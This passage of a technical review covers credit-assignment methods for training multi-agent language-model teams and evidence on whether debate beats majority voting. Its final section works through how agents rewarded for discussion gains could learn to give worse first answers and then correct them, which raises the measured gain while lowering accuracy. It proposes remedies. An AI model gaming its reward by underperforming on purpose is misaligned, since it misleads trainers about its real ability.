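Reliability falls mainly because the first message matters less in longer chains. Its alternatives differ about 25 times less in true value in the ten-agent chain than in the two-agent chain, while the noise only doubles. With $\sigma^2$ for the variance of the final score after a given alternative, the noise in one credit has variance

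$$\frac{\sigma^2 n}{c(n-1)} .$$

This formula doesn't contain the number of agents, and the observed noise stayed between 0.90 and 1.07 times the predicted value across all six workflows. Adding agents still makes credit harder to estimate if a fixed budget has to cover more messages.

More continuations would help, but perhaps slowly. If the variances in the table described every question equally well, each half would need about 19 continuations instead of two for agreement in the three-agent chain to reach 0.64. The same calculation predicts an agreement of 0.93 between two sets of 16 continuations in the two-agent chain, but the measured agreement was 0.73. Many alternatives may be too nearly equal for extra continuations to settle their order.

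Low reliability doesn't bias the credit, and training averages over many questions, so a weak signal can still accumulate. But a debater's opening message probably resembles the first message of the longer chains, because two other agents are solving the same problem and can correct mistakes in later rounds. The workflow with parallel solvers is the closest to simultaneous debate, but its reliability test covered the planner's message, not the solvers'.

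### Training results and the 512-token limit

Chen and colleagues compared training with C3 to training with MAGRPO and with MAPPO, a multi-agent form of PPO that uses a centralised value critic. Each method got eight final answers per question. The two baselines got them from eight independent runs, while C3 used a tree of two plans, each followed by four solutions. Each plan's four solutions serve both as its continuations and as alternatives to one another, so C3 needs ten messages per question where the baselines need 16.

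The main experiment limited each message to 512 tokens. The table gives average accuracy over five training runs, in per cent.

| Training | MATH500 | AIME 2025 | CMATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 69.3 | 3.3 | 95.3 | 92.9 |
| MAGRPO | 74.5 | 5.3 | 96.1 | 93.4 |
| C3 | 82.8 | 8.0 | 96.3 | 93.4 |

C3 beat MAGRPO by 8.3 points on MATH500, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.5 to 9.1. The differences on the other three sets could be due to chance. C3 also led on MATH500 in the three-agent chain, where it used 32% fewer training tokens than MAPPO and 40% fewer than MAGRPO.

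With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the gap on MATH500 nearly disappears.

| Model | MATH500 | Minerva | AMC23 | AIME | Training tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 88.5 | 59.2 | 75.8 | 28.6 | 0 |
| MAPPO | 88.9 | 59.6 | 78.3 | 29.9 | 191.9 |
| MAGRPO, before it diverged | 89.0 | 60.0 | 76.9 | 30.1 | – |
| C3 | 89.5 | 59.8 | 81.1 | 30.6 | 120.0 |

MAGRPO's training later broke down. Its answers reached the 2,048-token limit, and its final model scored 1.9% on MATH500. C3's largest gain over the untrained model, on AMC23, equals about two of the 40 problems. Each method was trained only once, so these results don't show how much the ranking would change with another run.

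The untrained model with the longer limit therefore scores higher on MATH500 than the C3-trained model with the shorter one. Much of C3's advantage in the main experiment may come from learning to finish within 512 tokens, since an answer cut off before its last line scores zero. This would fit the near-ties on GSM8K and CMATH, whose problems need less working, although those scores are also close to their maximum. The two experiments differ in other ways, including the training questions and how the models sample answers, so the limit may not explain the whole change.

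A difference in the training code may also have helped C3 learn brevity. The trainer divided each message's advantage by the message's length for MAPPO but not for C3, so a long, unfinished answer had more weight in C3's updates than a short one.

If C3 learned to be brief faster than MAGRPO from the same number of final answers, that would still be some evidence of a better training signal, but weaker evidence that the agents had learned to work together. Testing the untrained model at 512 tokens, and all the trained models at 2,048, would help distinguish brevity from cooperation.

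### What C3 would cost in a debate

Chen and colleagues did not train debaters. Applying their method to a debate with three agents and three rounds would mean assigning credit to nine messages. The count below is for four alternatives per message and four continuations of each alternative, with simultaneous messages held fixed.

| Round of the credited message | Alternatives | Messages in continuations | Total |
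|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 288 | 300 |
| 2 | 12 | 144 | 156 |
| 3 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| All | 36 | 432 | 468 |

A continuation from round 1 takes six new messages, and one from round 2 takes three. One from round 3 takes none, because the vote follows immediately. The total, excluding the original debate, is 468 messages, enough for 52 full debates. The number of messages in the continuations grows with the square of the number of agents. With nine agents, the total would be 3,996 messages, enough for 148 full nine-agent debates.

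This design lacks the efficiency of the two-agent experiment, where all ten messages in the tree also served as training examples. Only 36 of the 468 messages in this design receive credit, and the rest are generated only to score those 36. A nested tree could use more of the messages as training examples.

C3 may not be a good use of computation. If the final result after a first-round message is a coin flip, a shared reward with an ideal baseline has a noise variance of 0.25. C3 with four alternatives and four continuations reduces this to 0.083, a third as much, but has to generate 25 messages for each first-round message it credits. Running more ordinary debates could reduce the noise further with the same computation. In round 3, C3 needs no continuations, but a message in that final round can no longer persuade the other debaters.

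Crediting one randomly chosen message per debate would cut the average to 52 new messages, slightly fewer than six debates contain. Each message would be equally likely to be chosen, so the expected gradient would keep its direction, but the updates would be noisier. A fair test would compare C3 with a shared reward at the same number of generated tokens.

### Is removing an agent a biased measure?

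Chen and colleagues object that removing an agent changes what every later agent reads. A solver that normally receives a plan gets an empty space instead, and that alone may change its behavior. More runs don't reduce this shift, because the solver's input really is different. However, Li and colleagues prove in CCPO that subtracting the result obtained without an agent leaves that agent's expected gradient unchanged.

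Both claims are correct. Let $Q(a)$ be the team's expected score after message $a$, $V$ the average of $Q$ over the messages the agent might write, and $Q(\varnothing)$ the expected score with an empty message. The credit from removal is

$$Q(a) - Q(\varnothing) = \big[Q(a) - V\big] + \big[V - Q(\varnothing)\big] .$$

The first bracket is the advantage that C3 estimates. The second is the shift, which is the same for every message the agent might have written at that point. If two equally likely messages lead to success 90% and 70% of the time, and an empty message does so 60% of the time, removal gives them credits of 0.3 and 0.1, while C3 gives them +0.1 and −0.1 on average. The first message scores 0.2 higher than the second under both methods. Removal's credits are also 0.2 higher than C3's for both messages, but this constant shift cancels from the expected gradient like any other baseline.

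The shift does distort comparisons between agents. An agent whose possible messages are all equally useful has an advantage of zero whatever it writes, yet removal may give it a large credit every time. Removal is the appropriate method for finding out whether the team needs that agent, but C3 directly measures the quantity needed to choose between its messages. The shift also matters if a trainer keeps only messages whose credit passes a fixed threshold, because it could determine which agents' messages are kept.

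CCPO mostly avoids the problem in practice. All the Thinker's messages in a group answer the same prompt, so subtracting the group's average credit removes a constant shift. However, CCPO compresses large credits before that subtraction, which can still change their relative sizes.

To see how large the shift is, Chen and colleagues emptied the Reasoner's message at 150 points in the three-agent chain. They looked separately at 52 points where the Reasoner's message strongly influenced the final answer and the sampled alternatives differed in value. At those points, the team scored only 0.02 higher on average with the message than without it. The average absolute difference was 0.20, but some of that is sampling error. Even with 16 runs on each side, chance alone would produce an average absolute difference of about 0.14 on questions the team gets right half the time.

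### COSAC: estimating the score of a continuation

*COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) estimates the same advantage for teams that speak in a fixed order. It also samples continuations, but scores them with a simple model of the team's reward, fitted to the ordinary runs, instead of checking the final result of each one.

The basic model gives each agent's action $a_k$ a separate value $\varphi_k$ and adds the values up:

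$$\hat f(a_1, \dots, a_K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat\varphi_k(a_k) .$$

The trainer finds the values with ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the coefficients small. Whole messages vary too much to use directly, so the trainer first sorts them into bins. In a multiple-choice test, messages with the same answer letter go in the same bin.

An agent's credit then has two parts, one for its own choice and one for its influence on other agents. Suppose the right answer is C and the fitted model adds 0.3 for each agent that chooses it. Agent 1 chooses C half the time, so choosing it gives a direct credit of $0.3 - 0.15 = 0.15$. Agent 2 chooses C 80% of the time after agent 1 does and 40% of the time otherwise, an average of 60%. Agent 1's influence on agent 2 therefore adds $0.3 \times (0.8 - 0.6) = 0.06$, for a total of 0.21.

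The influence part of agent 1's credit comes from continuations of its actual text, so a persuasive argument for C can get more credit than a message that only states C. The last agent's credit has no influence part, so all its messages that choose C get the same credit on a given transcript, however good their reasoning.

A sum can't represent a majority vote exactly, because one agent's answer matters only when the others disagree. If three agents are each independently right half the time, the best additive model explains 75% of the variation in whether the vote is right. Adding terms for pairs of agents doesn't help, because the remaining 25% depends on all three at once. But in a two-agent game that rewarded matching odd or even choices, pair terms raised the share of explained variation from 18% to 64%.

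COSAC is more efficient than C3 when scoring takes a lot of time or compute, as it may with a large judge model or a physical robot. In a debate with a known answer, nearly all the compute goes to writing the messages, and checking the result takes almost none. COSAC still needs those messages, so a trainer that has already generated a continuation might as well score it with the real vote.

In the experiment closest to debate, four small Qwen models answered science questions in turn, each reading the earlier answers and reasoning. The reward was the share of models that chose the most common answer if that answer was right, and zero otherwise.

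| Method | Average reward during training | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| MAGRPO | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| C3 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| COSAC | 0.72 | 0.91 |

This comparison is weak evidence against C3. To give the methods similar numbers of reward checks, Deshmukh and colleagues allowed C3 two ordinary runs per training step and one replay per agent in each run. The other methods got eight ordinary runs. COSAC also got four continuations per agent in each run, or 128 per step, compared with C3's eight replays. Matching the methods by amount of generated text would have favoured C3 much more. The test also used only ten questions and trained each team repeatedly on a single one, so it measures how quickly a team learns one answer.

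On ten programming tasks, COSAC's average shortfall from the maximum reward during training was 61% smaller than MAGRPO's, a difference of borderline statistical significance ($p = 0.051$). One task accounts for 81% of the gain, and without it the reduction is 24%. COSAC did better than MAGRPO on four tasks, worse on four, and equally well on two.

### TRACER: scoring each message by itself

*TRACER* scores each message immediately, without running continuations. A proposer answers the question, and then a reviewer and the proposer alternate for up to five turns in all. At each turn, the trainer samples several alternative messages from the same prompt, as in C3. The proposer gets +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and the reviewer gets +1 for judging the current answer correctly and −1 for misjudging it.

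This gives each role clear credit and takes little compute, but it ignores how the message affects what follows. A reviewer earns the same reward for a correct objection whether or not it persuades the proposer. A proposer gets nothing extra for showing its steps in a way that makes its mistake easy to find.

Two small controllers also learn whether each agent should speak or skip its turn. Their only inputs are the turn number and a running count of the reviewer's approvals and objections. They learn by regret matching, which makes an action more likely if it would have done better than the current policy. Suppose the current answer is wrong and the proposer's new answer is right, so skipping is worth −1 and speaking is worth +1. If the controller speaks half the time, its average is 0, so the regret is +1 for speaking and −1 for skipping. If its regrets started at zero, the controller would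 then be certain to speak the next time the same situation came up. The comparison stops at the new answer, so it ignores whether a later turn would have corrected the old one anyway.

The trained systems below learned only from GSM8K. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B in per cent. GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult science questions with four options each.

| System | GSM8K | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond |
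|---|---|---|---|
| One untrained model, step-by-step prompt | 91.6 | 75.5 | 36.4 |
| One model trained with GRPO | 88.3 | 47.8 | 3.4 |
| MAPoRL | 83.9 | 10.0 | 20.7 |
| MAGRPO | 69.6 | 32.7 | 1.9 |
| TRACER | 89.0 | 61.2 | 35.4 |

TRACER beats the other trained systems but scores below the untrained model on all three sets. Several baselines score far below the 25% expected from guessing on GPQA-Diamond, so their answers must often have been unusable. MAGRPO's training also limited each message to 64 tokens, which leaves little room for mathematical reasoning. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which method assigns credit better.

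The trained TRACER team used about 1,014 tokens per GSM8K question, roughly half as many as MAPoRL, though the single model trained with GRPO used only 252. The same team scored 88.5% on GSM8K without any training, so training added half a point in total. With a smaller model, Phi-3 Mini, training added 3.5 points and brought the team to 88.0%, about the same as one copy of the model trained alone with GSPO.

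## How much of the score the discussion earns

A team's final accuracy depends on its first answers, the vote and the discussion. A shared accuracy reward rewards gains from all three alike, so the score can rise during training without the agents becoming better at debating.

### Separating the three

Write $a_1$ for the average accuracy of the individual first answers, $v_1$ for the accuracy of a vote among them, and $v_T$ for the accuracy of the vote after the last round. Then

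$$v_T = a_1 + (v_1 - a_1) + (v_T - v_1).$$

The score can be split into solo skill, the gain from voting and the gain from discussion. Computing these terms takes no extra model calls, because every debate already contains the debaters' first answers.

Suppose three agents write independent first answers and always agree by the last round. Training raises the accuracy of each first answer from 60% to 80%.

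| | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Individual first answers | 60.0 | 80.0 |
| Vote on first answers | 64.8 | 89.6 |
| Vote after discussion | 72.0 | 90.0 |
| Gain from voting | 4.8 | 9.6 |
| Gain from discussion | 7.2 | 0.4 |
| Answers that went from wrong to right | 18.0 | 12.0 |
| Answers that went from right to wrong | 6.0 | 2.0 |

Final accuracy is 18 points higher after training, but the gain from discussion almost disappears. This is partly because better first answers leave fewer mistakes to fix, but discussion also removes a smaller share of the first vote's errors, down from a fifth before training to 4% afterwards.

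The changes in individual answers in the last two rows need to be read alongside $v_T - v_1$. After training, six answers improve for every one that gets worse, but this doesn't establish that the discussion was productive. Agents that simply adopted the majority's first answer would raise individual accuracy from 80% to 89.6% without improving the vote.

### Untrained debate against a vote

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li tested five copies of a model on questions from seven datasets. They compared a vote on the copies' first answers with a vote after debate. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for debates in which every copy read every answer.

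| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0 | 62.0 |
| Vote on first answers | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Two rounds of debate | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Five rounds of debate | 70.5 | 67.6 |

Debate usually beat a single agent but lost to the vote. For Qwen, two-round debate trailed the vote only because of arithmetic, where debate scored 76% and the vote 99%. On the other six datasets, debate averaged 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. Llama's debates still trailed the vote by 2.5 points when arithmetic was excluded.

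Whether debate beats the vote can also depend on how a program extracts the answers. When Choi and colleagues used an older extraction method on Qwen's grade-school maths answers, debate led the vote by 75.3% to 67.0%, but the vote led by 94.0% to 88.7% when they told the agents to state the final answer in a fixed format. Training on accuracy teaches agents to write answers that the scoring program can extract, so better formatting could also be mistaken for better debating.

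Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) found in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* that discussion can lower accuracy. They formed ten teams of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and ran two rounds of debate on 100 questions from each of three datasets, with five random seeds. On common-sense questions, all ten teams scored 0.8 to 8.0 points lower after debate than in the first vote. Seven teams got worse on MMLU, but six improved on grade-school maths. The team of one Llama and two Mistral agents lost 12 points on MMLU, while the team with one of each model gained 5.6.

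Agents changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Conformity would produce this pattern, but so would difficulty, since a question that only one agent gets right is probably hard, and that agent may be unsure of its answer. Telling the models that they would be rewarded only for correct answers didn't reduce the harmful changes, but this was only an instruction, so it is weak evidence about the effect of training on such a reward.

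Later results are less negative. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) tested 23 open models and found more corrections than harmful changes. Three agents debating for three rounds averaged 84.4% on four tasks, compared with 80.4% for one agent and 84.8% for a vote among nine independent answers. In a test with mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after the first exchange and then stayed flat through five rounds. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate did slightly better than voting on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out. Untrained debate seems to perform about as well as voting on average, though particular teams can do much better or worse.

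### What agents change without their peers

An agent may change its answer just because a prompt asks it to think again. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with five copies of GPT-4o and 4,900 difficult multiple-choice questions. When the first answers disagreed, each agent answered again under three separate conditions: with no peer messages, with only its peers' answers, and with their answers and reasoning.

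Agents changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered without seeing any peer message, 47% after seeing their peers' answers and 51% after seeing their peers' reasoning. Of the answers they had kept when reconsidering alone, they switched 29% to a peer's answer once they saw what their peers had chosen. Of those 960 switches, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

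The first vote was right on 76.22% of all questions. Reflection alone raised this to 77.35%, and full debate reached the same figure with 57% more tokens. Compared with reflection, debate corrected 107 group answers and made 107 others wrong. On the disputed questions, individual answers were nearly four points more accurate after debate than after reflection, but the vote was no more accurate.

*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) suggests that even one longer answer can do better than debate. On a hard subset of MMLU, a single Qwen agent told to work carefully and check its answer scored 66.7% using 619 tokens, while debate scored 60.7% using 17,401.

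Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, ran a similar reflection control with three newer or comparable open models. Debate beat the first vote by 1.2 points for two of them and by an inconclusive 0.5 for the third. But all three agents ended on the same wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 points more often after debate than after reflection. To express this loss of independence, Batra and colleagues convert the correlation $\rho$ between the agents' correctness into an effective number of independent voters:

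$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3}{1 + 2\rho}.$$

On questions where the agents initially disagreed, twelve rounds of debate left 1.02 to 1.07 effective voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after reflection. Agreement at the end of a long debate is therefore only slightly stronger evidence than one agent's answer.

Statements of agreement or disagreement also don't show that an agent has changed position. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), teams of two or three models debated 50 opinion questions. Agents reported strong agreement with the previous speaker in at least 70.7% of replies under friendly instructions and at most 19.3% under hostile ones. Yet their first and last choices matched in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. Privately ordering one agent to oppose its partner raised the partner's rate of switching only from 6.4% to 7.7%. The questions have no right answers,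 so the study can't show whether debate improves accuracy, but it suggests that a bonus for phrases like "I agree" or "but I think" would reward tone more than influence.

### Why discussion might not help on average

*Debate or Vote* also offers a theoretical explanation, in which an agent's belief is modelled as an urn of balls, with a colour for each possible answer. The agent answers by drawing a ball at random and putting it back. After each round, it adds a ball of the matching colour for every answer it reads, including its own.

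Suppose five agents have identical urns, with 6 of the 10 balls standing for the right answer. Each agent expects to read three right answers out of five, so its expected belief in the right answer afterwards is $(6+3)/(10+5) = 0.6$, the same as before. With $\alpha$ right balls out of $A$, a current belief of $p_{t-1} = \alpha/A$ and $N$ agents,

$$\mathbb{E}[p_t] = \frac{\alpha + N p_{t-1}}{A + N} = p_{t-1}.$$

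A martingale is a process whose expected next value equals its current value. In any one debate the agents may move towards or away from the truth, but these movements cancel out on average.

This result concerns individual beliefs, and discussion can still make the majority vote less accurate. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 68% of the time. If discussion brings them all to the same answer while individual accuracy stays at 60%, the vote is also right only 60% of the time, and the gain from voting is lost.

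The proof assumes that agents count answers and ignore arguments, and that a wrong answer carries as much weight as a right one. It also assumes that each agent's belief in the right answer equals the average belief among the agents it reads. This holds for identical agents that all read one another, but it can fail in mixed teams or sparse networks.

Real agents respond to their peers' reasoning as well as their answers. When Batra and colleagues showed Qwen only its peers' reasoning, its preference shifted more than twice as far as when they showed it only the answers. The accuracy measurements in *Debate or Vote* also fit the theory only roughly. Most of the averages stay nearly flat from round 1 to round 5, but Qwen's accuracy on formal logic falls from 49% to 40%. On arithmetic, Qwen scores 81% as a single agent and 54% in round 1. If round 1 means the first exchange, as the numbering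 suggests, the theory does not account for a large initial drop.

Training could break the balance by making right arguments more persuasive than wrong ones. Let $c$ be the chance that discussion corrects a wrong answer and $h$ the chance that it spoils a right one. Individual accuracy then moves from $a$ to

$$a' = a + (1-a)c - ah .$$

With $a = 0.6$, $c = 0.3$ and $h = 0.2$, the two effects cancel and accuracy stays at 60%. If training cuts $h$ to 0.05, accuracy rises to 69%. Rewarding accuracy after discussion encourages this kind of change, provided the agents can learn to tell sound arguments from unsound ones. Park and colleagues' grade-school maths results fit this account, since most of the gain came from keeping right answers.

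Choi and colleagues broke the balance artificially by locking in any right answer as soon as an agent gave it. For Qwen, this raised average accuracy after five rounds from 71% to 83%. The figure overstates what better discussion could achieve, because each agent gets several attempts and needs to be right only once. Two practical versions, which favoured the previous round's majority answer, did better than ordinary debate but never beat the plain vote on average.

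### A fair test of trained debate

Comparing a trained team's votes before and after discussion isolates the effect of the later rounds, but those rounds also use more computation. Three agents debating for three rounds write nine messages. If each independent answer is right 70% of the time, a majority vote among three is right 78% of the time and a vote among nine is right 90% of the time. A debate that raises accuracy from 78% to 85% would then show a gain from discussion but still be less accurate than a vote among nine independent answers. Real models' errors are correlated, so nine answers would help less than this, and a direct comparison is needed to measure how much less.

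The vote used as a baseline for debate should come from single agents trained on the same questions, with the same reward and the same amount of generated text. Otherwise the debaters may score higher just because they had more training. A second control should use agents trained to revise their own answers without seeing other agents' answers. MAPoRL's test without discussion lacked this control.

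Debate and the method it is compared with should also generate the same number of tokens at test time, though this doesn't account for the tokens they read. In Ferreira and colleagues' comparison, debate generated only 6% more tokens than the nine-answer vote but processed 3.4 times as many in total. Long transcripts had also overflowed some models' context windows unnoticed. Fixing this turned a 1.8-point deficit for debate into a tie, so a fair test requires checking that agents receive the whole transcript.

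Detecting a small gain from debate over voting takes many questions. Suppose that on 15% of questions, either debate or voting is right but not both. With 500 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 1.7 points, so a two-point lead could easily be chance. With 1,500 questions, the standard error falls to one point. The test also needs several training runs with different seeds, because more questions can't show whether another run would give the same result.

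The agents should also be paired with unfamiliar partners, including weaker ones and ones that share a wrong answer. Each agent's own gain matters in these pairings because a weak debater in the GSM8K partner experiment could score well by copying a strong one.

Two of the 2026 training studies meet part of this standard. *Learning from Self-Debate* compares votes before and after debate, includes a run with slightly less generated training text than its single-answer baseline, and tests mixed teams. Its gains of up to 4.9 points from discussion are the best evidence here that training can improve the discussion itself. But the vote before debate uses five answers and the full debate uses ten, so these gains don't show that debate would beat a ten-answer vote.

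MARTI comes closer to an even comparison, because it compared trained debate with a vote among four answers from one trained agent. If those debates had two agents and two rounds, as in its main comparison, both sides wrote four answers. Debate scored two points higher, but this is weak evidence without repeated training runs.

### Rewarding the gain over the first vote

If the aim is better discussion, it is tempting to reward only what discussion adds. Let $R_1$ be 1 if the first vote is right and $R_T$ be 1 if the last vote is right, with 0 otherwise. The reward

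$$D = R_T - R_1$$

is +1 when discussion corrects the group, −1 when it misleads the group and 0 when it changes nothing. Agents no longer earn anything for questions they would have got right by voting.

This does no harm for messages after the first round. The agents write those messages after the first vote, so $R_1$ is just a baseline, like the generators' score in MADA-RL.

If first answers also earn $D$, a correct first vote lowers the reward. Suppose that when agents answer honestly, the first vote is right 80% of the time and the last vote 90% of the time, so the average reward is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. If they all give wrong first answers and then correct themselves, and the last vote is right 85% of the time, the average reward is 0.85. The measured gain from discussion rises from 10 points to 85, although final accuracy falls from 90% to 85%.

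Adding the final score to the reward doesn't reliably fix this. With a reward of $R_T + \lambda D$, the honest team gets $0.9 + 0.1\lambda$ and the team that gives bad first answers gets $0.85 + 0.85\lambda$, which is higher once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.07.

Agents can learn to give worse first answers without planning any deception, because the policy gradient reinforces whatever first answers precede a large gain from discussion, including rushed guesses that leave most of the reasoning for round 2. Final accuracy might hardly change, so a trainer who tracks only the final score and the gain could mistake this for better debating, unless they also check whether first-answer accuracy has fallen.

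One remedy is to take the first answers from a frozen model, so that training can't make them worse. Another, as in potential-based shaping, is to give the team $R_1$ for its first vote and then $D$ for the discussion, and to count both rewards when training the first answers. These add up to $R_T$, the original shared reward. The gain over the first vote is therefore safer as a measurement than as a reward, and even as a measurement it needs to be reported with the accuracy of the first answers.
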